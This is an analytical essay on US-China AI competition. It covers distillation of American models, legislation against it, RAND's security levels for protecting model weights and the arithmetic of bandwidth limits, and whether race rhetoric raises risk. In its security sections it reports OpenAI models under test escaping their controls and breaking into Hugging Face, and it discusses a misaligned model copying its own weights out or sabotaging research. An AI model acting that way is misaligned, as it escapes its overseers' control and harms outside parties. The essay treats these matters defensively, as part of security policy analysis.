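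CNAS makes a more persuasive argument from the behaviour of Chinese companies. These are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and they have gone to great lengths to distil American models, which would be a remarkable mistake if they gained nothing from it. CNAS also quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show by how much. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions on the distillers, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one laboratory.

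Lambert gives the best reasons to think the gain is limited. Collecting more answers doesn't reliably produce a better model. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a strong teacher's output. Developers also now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes. The model has to generate these attempts itself, which takes chips. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field and needs examples to start from, and that its importance is falling. He builds open models with data from other companies' models, so he knows the technique well but also has a stake in it staying acceptable.

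The White House's April memorandum on distillation acknowledged that copied models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation improves a model's ability to break into networks, which is the important unknown for infrastructure. Better commercial models could reach the Chinese state. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models.

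### Washington's response

In the April memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop good defences and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about three Chinese laboratories, and it sent Beijing a formal message. In June, as part of a wider directive on military AI, President Trump ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

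Congress is considering a stronger measure. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously a week later. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that distil American models and the networks that sell them false accounts. Officials would publish their names in a list, then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. The president could also choose whether to freeze their assets. Just Security defends this discretion because it would let the president offer to withhold sanctions if the distillers stop.

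The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Just Security had suggested in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Members of both parties also proposed a milder bill in October, under which the government's standards institute would issue guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

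The executive branch could act without a new law, but by mid-October it had not put the Chinese model companies on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to hold back Chinese AI models. In Just Security's view, the most serious would be limits on critical mineral exports.

Even determined enforcement would leave gaps. Lohn isn't sure that current law prohibits distillation, whether as hacking, copyright infringement or economic espionage, and he doubts that the bill is strong enough to do what its title promises. CNAS points out that listing a company might not stop Americans from answering its queries, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat the use of a model as an export. Resellers can close and reopen under new names. Chinese developers can also buy other people's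 conversations with American models, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct distillation. Interconnects considers a complete block almost impossible and expects limits on chip sales to achieve much more.

Even if Washington stopped distillation, the effect might not last. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. China also has few firms that sell expert training data, but the essay predicts that more will appear once there is demand. The case for the bill, like the case for chip controls, is therefore that it might delay Chinese labs by an unknown number of months.

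### What free Chinese models do to the value of theft

A hacker who can download a good model has less reason to steal one. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The free Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped contain the incident, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). A free model that helps professionals deal with a serious break-in is probably useful to attackers too.

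The benefit of stealing a model depends on how much better it is than the best model the thief could have had anyway. On cyber tasks, that lead was roughly half a year in mid-2026. It may not help against a small utility with default passwords, because a free model is already good enough. But the jump in OpenAI's results on Zero Energy within a few months suggests that the lead could help a great deal against a hardened network for as long as it lasts.

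Prepositioning is slow, and a group that stays in networks for five years can usually wait half a year for a better model. Stolen weights would matter most if a war over Taiwan broke out during those months, or if hackers used them to find many unknown flaws before anyone else did. A free model also makes it easier for a state to hide its part in an attack, because criminals, Iranian hackers and students can download the same one.

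Chinese developers could stop giving their best models away, though Lambert notes that Xi Jinping committed to openness as a strategy in a summer 2026 speech. The value of theft also depends on American policy, because China has more to gain from stealing weights when the American lead is larger. If the United States had the lead that McGuire and Anthropic want, one successful theft would gain China a year and a half or two years instead of six months.

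## What it takes to protect model weights from a state

An American company with a lead that long would have to guard its weights against the best hackers Beijing could assign to steal them. Most of the terms for discussing this problem come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) worked out what it would take to stop different kinds of attacker.

### RAND's five levels

Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, or "attack vectors". Some are common, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before the company buys it, and staging an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets.

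The team then estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). OC1 covers hobbyists, and OC5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
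| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly limited ways to use the weights; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks; eight layers |

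RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and may attract attention, and few employees need a full copy to do their jobs.

A company at SL3 has to assume that some attackers work for it or know of flaws that its own staff have missed. At SL4 it has to assume that they know of many such flaws and have techniques years ahead of public knowledge. RAND therefore advises companies at that level to stop trusting ordinary software for critical protections and build them into hardware. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond any criminal group but feasible for a state, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them. Heavy spending on one kind of defence doesn't make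 up for a gap in another, since a thief can take a forgotten second copy of the weights however well the first is protected.

Whether a model needs SL4 or SL5 protection depends mostly on how badly a state wants it. RAND thinks the leading states can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Volt Typhoon, with its hundreds of victims, looks more like OC4. A state might well use an OC5 operation to steal the best American model, in which case an AI company would face a more capable attack than Volt Typhoon's record suggests.

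The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and it wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to specify SL5 in detail. The draft describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The group wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on what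 takes longest, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that doesn't commit their companies to anything.

Under the draft, the company would develop and train its most important models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only code the company had tested and signed could run there, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter a secure area without an escort, and nobody could work there alone.

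Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has poisoned. They also aren't sure that encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a state. If it can't, companies would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, and training one model across several sites might become impossible. Today's chips aren't secure enough either. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and commercial chipmakers don't plan for attackers who can physically handle the chip. Fixing this requires influencing chip designs years in advance.

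The isolated network also can't serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research, so that using a model internally is worth more than selling it. A company that sells access has to run the model on machines that answer requests from the internet, and RAND thought in 2024 that protecting such machines to SL5 would need more research. For the next few years, then, SL5 would mostly protect models before release. Covino and Delaney, who see the theft of unreleased models as the main danger, would count that as most of what matters. But once the company sells access to a model, it has to run the same weights on less protected machines.

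### How long it takes to copy a model

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest of these measures to put numbers on. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second takes

8 trillion ÷ 100 million = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At 1 megabit per second it takes

8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

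Without a limit on outbound data, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer the whole model in about 13 minutes, possibly before anyone had read the first alert.

The extra time gives defenders more chances to notice. If they have a 5% chance of spotting the copying on any given day, a thief who needs 22 hours will probably get away with it, but one who needs 93 days has less than a 1% chance of finishing unseen. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, however, the slower thief still succeeds about nine times in ten. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years, which shows that the daily chance can be that low, at least where monitoring is poor. A company therefore needs good monitoring as well as a limit.

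A strict enough bandwidth limit can work even if nobody notices the theft, because a model loses value as rivals catch up. If Chinese models are seven months behind, a stolen model that takes 93 days to copy would still be about four months ahead of them when the copying finished. At 0.43 megabits per second, copying would take the full seven months, and the stolen model would be no better than what China already had. An 18-month lead would require a stricter limit of about 0.17 megabits per second.

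But the company has to send its own work out through the same connection. One megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens of text each second, enough for about 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. That might be enough for a research team, but a public service with millions of users would need far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to it. Who is right probably depends on whether the model serves customers or only the company's own researchers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of data that has to leave by processing more of it inside the enclave and sending out only the results.

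Researchers are also working on ways to detect weight copying disguised as ordinary traffic. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes how a company could rerun a small sample of its model's answers on trusted machines and investigate any that differ from what the model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme of this kind. Its designers hope it will increase the time needed for covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years, and they present it as a step from SL3 to SL4.

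A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the draft standard also covers doors, guards and vetting at length. The limit protects small models less well, since one with 30 billion parameters would take under three days to copy at 1 megabit per second. It also doesn't prevent distillation, which uses answers the company intends to send out, or sabotage by an intruder who wants to damage a model and doesn't need to take it.

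### Protecting training methods

A limit on outgoing data is also nearly useless for protecting the methods a company uses to build its models, because a valuable idea may fit on one page. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. It estimates that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year.

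The paper identifies 44 ways methods can leak and defines five levels of protection for them, matching the levels for weights. The experts consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit human contacts and careless procedures. An employee who says too much at a conference can do as much damage as a hacker. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up information so that few people know the whole of a method and few computers hold it.

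The two lower levels of protection for a company's methods consist mostly of good practice that many frontier companies may already follow. The top two could involve restricting researchers' travel and communication, vetting staff to government standards and working in shielded rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with daily work more than weight security does, because conversations are harder to secure than files. They accept that a company might sensibly protect its weights to level 4 and its methods only to level 2. That seems reasonable for a company worried mainly about Chinese hackers using its model, but less so for one that wants to stay ahead for years, because methods carry over to later models.

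### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She considers SL3 well below what a company needs to defend against China.

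Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact grade. But Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic conceded the main point in its own August risk report. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards did not cover state attackers with novel techniques or sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

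Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, according to the company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic said then that it expected to need a higher standard to stop state-level thieves, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some other developers had made no public commitment on weight security.

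A break-in at OpenAI in July suggests that an attacker may not need to be a state to get into an AI company's systems. According to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), the security start-up Hacktron took over two employees' accounts and reportedly reached the company's internal code. Harjas concludes that state hackers could easily steal AI companies' secrets. This is plausible for training methods, since much of a method is in the code. It is less plausible for weights, because a company can guard them separately and nobody has said that Hacktron got near them.

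Leading models have also leaked without the involvement of Chinese intelligence. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Voluntary measures and government help

So far the American government has mostly left weight security to the companies. Another commentary in War on the Rocks rejects the argument, made by supporters of this approach, that companies already have strong reasons to keep their models away from China. A company does lose money and standing if someone steals its best model. But if hackers then use the model to attack a power grid, most of the harm falls on other people, so the company has less reason to pay for protection than the country does, and its rivals may skip the expense. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security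 adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it.

The government could instead help the companies. Rosen thinks they need classified assessments of the threat and specialised expertise that only the state has, and Covino and Delaney also say that companies can't secure their unreleased models alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the military, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI standards centre agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. That would give companies a tested design to copy, and might settle some of the arguments among RAND's experts about which measures are worth their cost. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) included sharing threat information and strengthening defences among its recommendations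 on Chinese AI.

Government help is easier to pass than regulation, and parts of SL5 probably can't happen without that help. But it doesn't oblige companies to do anything, and they have known about the gap in their security for years.

### Lohn's proposals and other mandates

Lohn wants Congress to set mandatory security standards. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act already require AI companies to report incidents and protect their systems, but he finds those requirements generic and abstract. He wants the federal rules to be more specific and to apply only to companies that can afford to comply. SB-53 offers two ways to identify such companies: how much computing they buy and whether their annual revenue is at least $500 million.

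A separate RAND study, which compared seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, warned that overly strict rules could limit innovation, shut out small firms and make American companies less competitive. A revenue threshold protects the small firms, but companies above it could still become less innovative and less competitive.

If Congress won't act, Lohn suggests copying the rules for pipelines and railways. The Transportation Security Administration issued security directives for both and kept them in force under Biden and Trump. CISA has the equivalent role for information technology, so it may be able to direct AI companies to improve their security, or at least to report breaches, though Lohn isn't certain it has the power. CISA is also short of staff and would struggle to inspect defences against the world's best hackers.

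*America's Endangered AI* goes further and calls for a single set of binding minimum controls on weight storage, training and insider access. It would have Congress designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which would let CISA set basic requirements and receive mandatory incident reports. The designation alone wouldn't achieve much. Water, energy and transport already have it, and the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon still broke into networks in all three sectors. RAND noted in 2024 that the rules and resources for such sectors had not reliably kept foreign states out.

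Lohn also proposes that Congress demand assurances that the companies can protect their technology before giving them the public support they want, so that the benefits don't go to China. The companies are asking for energy and water, financial backing for data centres, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. CNAS (2026) similarly suggests making basic security a condition of approving AI infrastructure. Setting such conditions may be the most practical of the proposals, because the companies need the approvals soon and it is much cheaper to design security into a data centre than to add it later.

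Congress could require SL4 by a fixed date, with buildings and chips that leave SL5 possible. No company would meet SL5 today, and meeting SL3 would give almost no assurance that the weights were safe from China. Inspectors would need access to internal systems, or their verdicts would be open to the same objection that Anthropic made to RAND's.

### The export rule on weights

The government has also tried treating weights as an export. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, companies would have needed a licence to send some weights abroad. Such a rule can stop a company from running its best model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre, but it can't stop hackers from stealing the weights. Abolishing the licence requirement in November removed a possible check on where companies keep their weights, but did little to change how well they guard them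 at home.

Export law can also do damage if officials apply it too broadly. According to an analysis in Lawfare, up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. A ban on access by foreign nationals, like the one in June, stops many of a company's engineers from using the model they built.

### The costs

Rosen expects stronger security to slow research, because companies would have to isolate their systems, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better tools can reduce the slowdown by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

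Nobody has published a reliable cost estimate for SL5. The draft standard calls for buildings that meet the rules for handling American intelligence secrets, chips that are not yet on sale, and years of staff vetting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies could make some improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. A company therefore needs to start before its models are obviously worth an OC5 operation.

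Secrecy has drawbacks that are harder to see. If each researcher knows only part of a project, fewer people can notice a problem with the whole. Outside testers and academics would find it harder to examine a heavily guarded model, and the company could cite security to refuse awkward requests. As a result, the public would know less about the most important models than about others. One remedy is to vet independent testers and let them work inside the secure area, but the company would have to want them there or a regulator would have to insist.

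### What weight security does for AI safety

People who worry about losing control of AI also have good reason to want strong weight security, because a developer can withdraw a dangerous model only while it controls every copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could spread an unrestricted copy widely. This would be just as bad whether the thief were a state, a criminal or a disgruntled employee.

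A misaligned model might also try to copy itself elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a kind of insider threat and say that the defences against it overlap substantially with those against a state. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows copying of the weights, whether a hacker or the model is doing it. Money spent on keeping out Chinese hackers would therefore provide some protection against loss of control, even if the Chinese threat turned out to be exaggerated.

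The current draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI, though later versions are expected to include them. Some protections against theft also do little against a misaligned model. Vetting employees doesn't reveal a model's aims, and a company has to give the model data, tools and computing power to get useful work out of it. Without ever leaving the company's servers, the model could still sabotage the research it was helping with.

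Preventing the theft of model weights does not stop a company's own models from attacking others. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, although nobody had stolen anything from OpenAI. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed its part in the attack days after Hugging Face had announced it. "What happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside of them," an expert said in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026). A network with no outside connections would probably have contained the models, but it would not have changed what they were willing to do, which OpenAI would still have had to find out before giving them access to anything important.

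Harjas accepts everything that advocates of racing say about the Chinese threat, but concludes that the United States should hold its companies back for now. He argues that if Chinese hackers can take whatever American companies build, the companies should secure their model weights before pushing the frontier further, because a stolen model would wipe out the lead that might have allowed slower and safer development. His conclusion matters only if a company with a secure lead would actually slow down.

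## Whether the argument makes the race more dangerous

Anthropic's case for a large lead also assumes that a company far ahead would be more careful and that a close race would be more dangerous. Critics of the racing argument think that constant warnings about China lead both countries to build AI faster and less carefully.

The critics' argument requires both that talk of a race makes the two countries move faster and that moving faster makes AI less safe. Someone who believes the countries are racing could still reject either claim. Several critics also doubt that China was racing to begin with.

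### What China is racing for

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and two others. The article finds little sign that Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. The March 2026 five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require.

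A government may not publish its most ambitious plans, so its conduct is better evidence of them than its public statements. Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying American chips. If it expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world, it would probably take every chip it could get.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but the companies have invested far less in it than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In July 2026 Beijing was reportedly planning its own law against AI theft. Such a law would suggest that officials think Chinese companies have something worth stealing, but it wouldn't show that Beijing is pursuing AGI, because a country that mainly wanted AI for its factories would have the same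 reason to pass it.

Beijing's aims matter less to the argument about infrastructure than to arguments about AGI. Chinese hackers could use a commercial model against a water utility even if the government wanted the model only to improve manufacturing.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the word "race". The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but they see no such finish line in AI. Methods also spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that leaders have kept some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, to themselves for decades. They think AI is different because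 so much of it spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs.

They may have been too quick to dismiss the main exception, AI that speeds up its own development. In May they expected diminishing returns to let rivals catch up. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). That makes a lasting lead easier to imagine, though it doesn't prove that a lead would last. McGuire's argument doesn't depend on a permanent lead, because even a temporary lead of seven months could give Mozilla time to fix its browser.

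### Who promoted the race story

According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China in AI date from 2017, when Beijing announced that it wanted to be a world leader in the field by 2030. American companies soon used these fears to argue for public money and against restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

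Military suppliers benefited too. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts from it. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win the AI war.

Opponents of safety rules have used the same story. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its head argued that differing state laws would help China surge ahead.

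This is good evidence that the story is useful to the people who tell it. That is a reason to check their claims, but not to assume the claims are false. Their interests also differ. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, including China, while Anthropic says America wins by withholding chips. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its American rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

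Some of the money came from people worried about AI itself. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and the Georgetown centre CSET. According to Transformer, both helped shape Biden's chip restrictions. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its own main funder, so the same donor has paid for work on both sides of this dispute.

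Some American hostility toward China comes from what China did, not from Silicon Valley's lobbying. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon spent years inside the networks of American utilities, which gives Americans who learn of it a reason to distrust Beijing. Lobbyists can still exaggerate what follows from the intrusions.

### Whether talk of a race speeds it up

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because he fears that it could become self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson describe how this could happen. One country invests in AI because it feels threatened, the other sees the investment as a threat and invests more, and each round seems to confirm that the danger was real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that American racing makes a rival more likely to race. Supporters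 of racing tend to assume that the rival will race whatever the United States does.

The best evidence that talk changes behaviour comes from Washington. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the race showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI, which had required basic safety reporting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was ordering the military to adopt AI, has since written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is close to an open statement of what the critics fear.

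There is less evidence from China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single remark, but it describes a plausible way that American slogans could weaken the Chinese officials and researchers whom American safety advocates need most.

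Beijing's response to Amodei in September 2026 shows how hard it is to separate reactions to talk of a race from reactions to policy. In an essay, he had proposed slowing AI and eventually coordinating with China, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. These objections are mostly to the chip restrictions and Anthropic's motives, so softer language about the race might not have answered them.

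China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls to slow down as "fearmongering". But Scott Singer, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this reflects the state of relations more than a settled position, and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026).

If the critics' evidence is right and Beijing still puts adoption ahead of AGI after nine years of American talk about a race, that talk has not yet had the effect they fear. They can reply that the effect takes time, or that China would have been even more cautious without the talk, but both replies are hard to test. Nobody has shown that American rhetoric caused a particular increase in Chinese spending on frontier AI, and China's 2017 plan came before most of that rhetoric.

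### A model of racing and safety

Even if talk makes rivals race harder, it doesn't necessarily make them less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of one way that racing harder could reduce safety.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

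A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad each team finds a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader would like to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which makes winning worth about *s* − *d* to it. If it accepts defeat instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will accept defeat as long as

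*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader's safety is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d* is larger than *e*. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Halving the lead to 0.2 while enmity stays at 0.5 also raises it to 60%.

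| Lead (*d*) | Risk at enmity 0.25 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The model supports part of each side's case. Theft of an American AI model would shrink the lead and so raise the risk, as Anthropic fears. Hostile talk would also raise the risk by increasing enmity, as the critics say.

A policy can both lengthen the lead and increase enmity. Suppose tighter chip controls doubled the lead from 0.4 to 0.8 but angered Beijing enough to double enmity from 0.5 to 1. The risk would stay at 20%. In this model, a policy that lengthens the lead makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. McGuire hopes to extend the lead from seven months to 18, which would multiply it by about 2.6. If the lead in the model grew as much, the race would be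 safer even if enmity doubled. But if smuggling and rented chips kept the lead where it was, the same controls would only increase enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can rise when teams know one another's abilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1, whose abilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the paper's formulas give a risk of 50% if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and about 67% if both teams know both abilities. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. So spying could increase the risk even if the spies stole nothing useful, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

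### Where the model could mislead

The numbers are only illustrations. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between two countries, and a lead of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any number of months.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that nobody can stop, but less so for an American AI that escapes and damages mostly American networks. A government that expected its rival to suffer most from an accident would have less reason to be careful.

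Only the winner's safety matters in the model, but the team in second place may finish its AI a few months later and cause a disaster of its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that models from companies such as DeepSeek were as dangerous as American ones but lacked the protections that American companies add (Clark, 2025). His evidence is old for this field and comes from a competitor of those companies. If he is still right, American caution would reduce the danger from American models but not from the Chinese models that followed.

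Safety may also slow developers less than the model assumes. David Sacks, who wants America to win the race, said in September that trading some performance for reliability was good business. He added that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports his remarks. Its title is a complaint that Americans bring China into the argument whether or not they want to slow AI down.

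The most serious limitation is that each team chooses its safety once and can't react to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies over time. Each company earns more as its technology improves and less as its rival's does, but pushing the technology further may cause a disaster that ends everyone's profits. Either company can stop for good at any moment and keep earning from what it has built.

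If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, neither goes past a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. But if each takes long enough to find out that the other has stopped, both may keep going forever, which would make a disaster certain.

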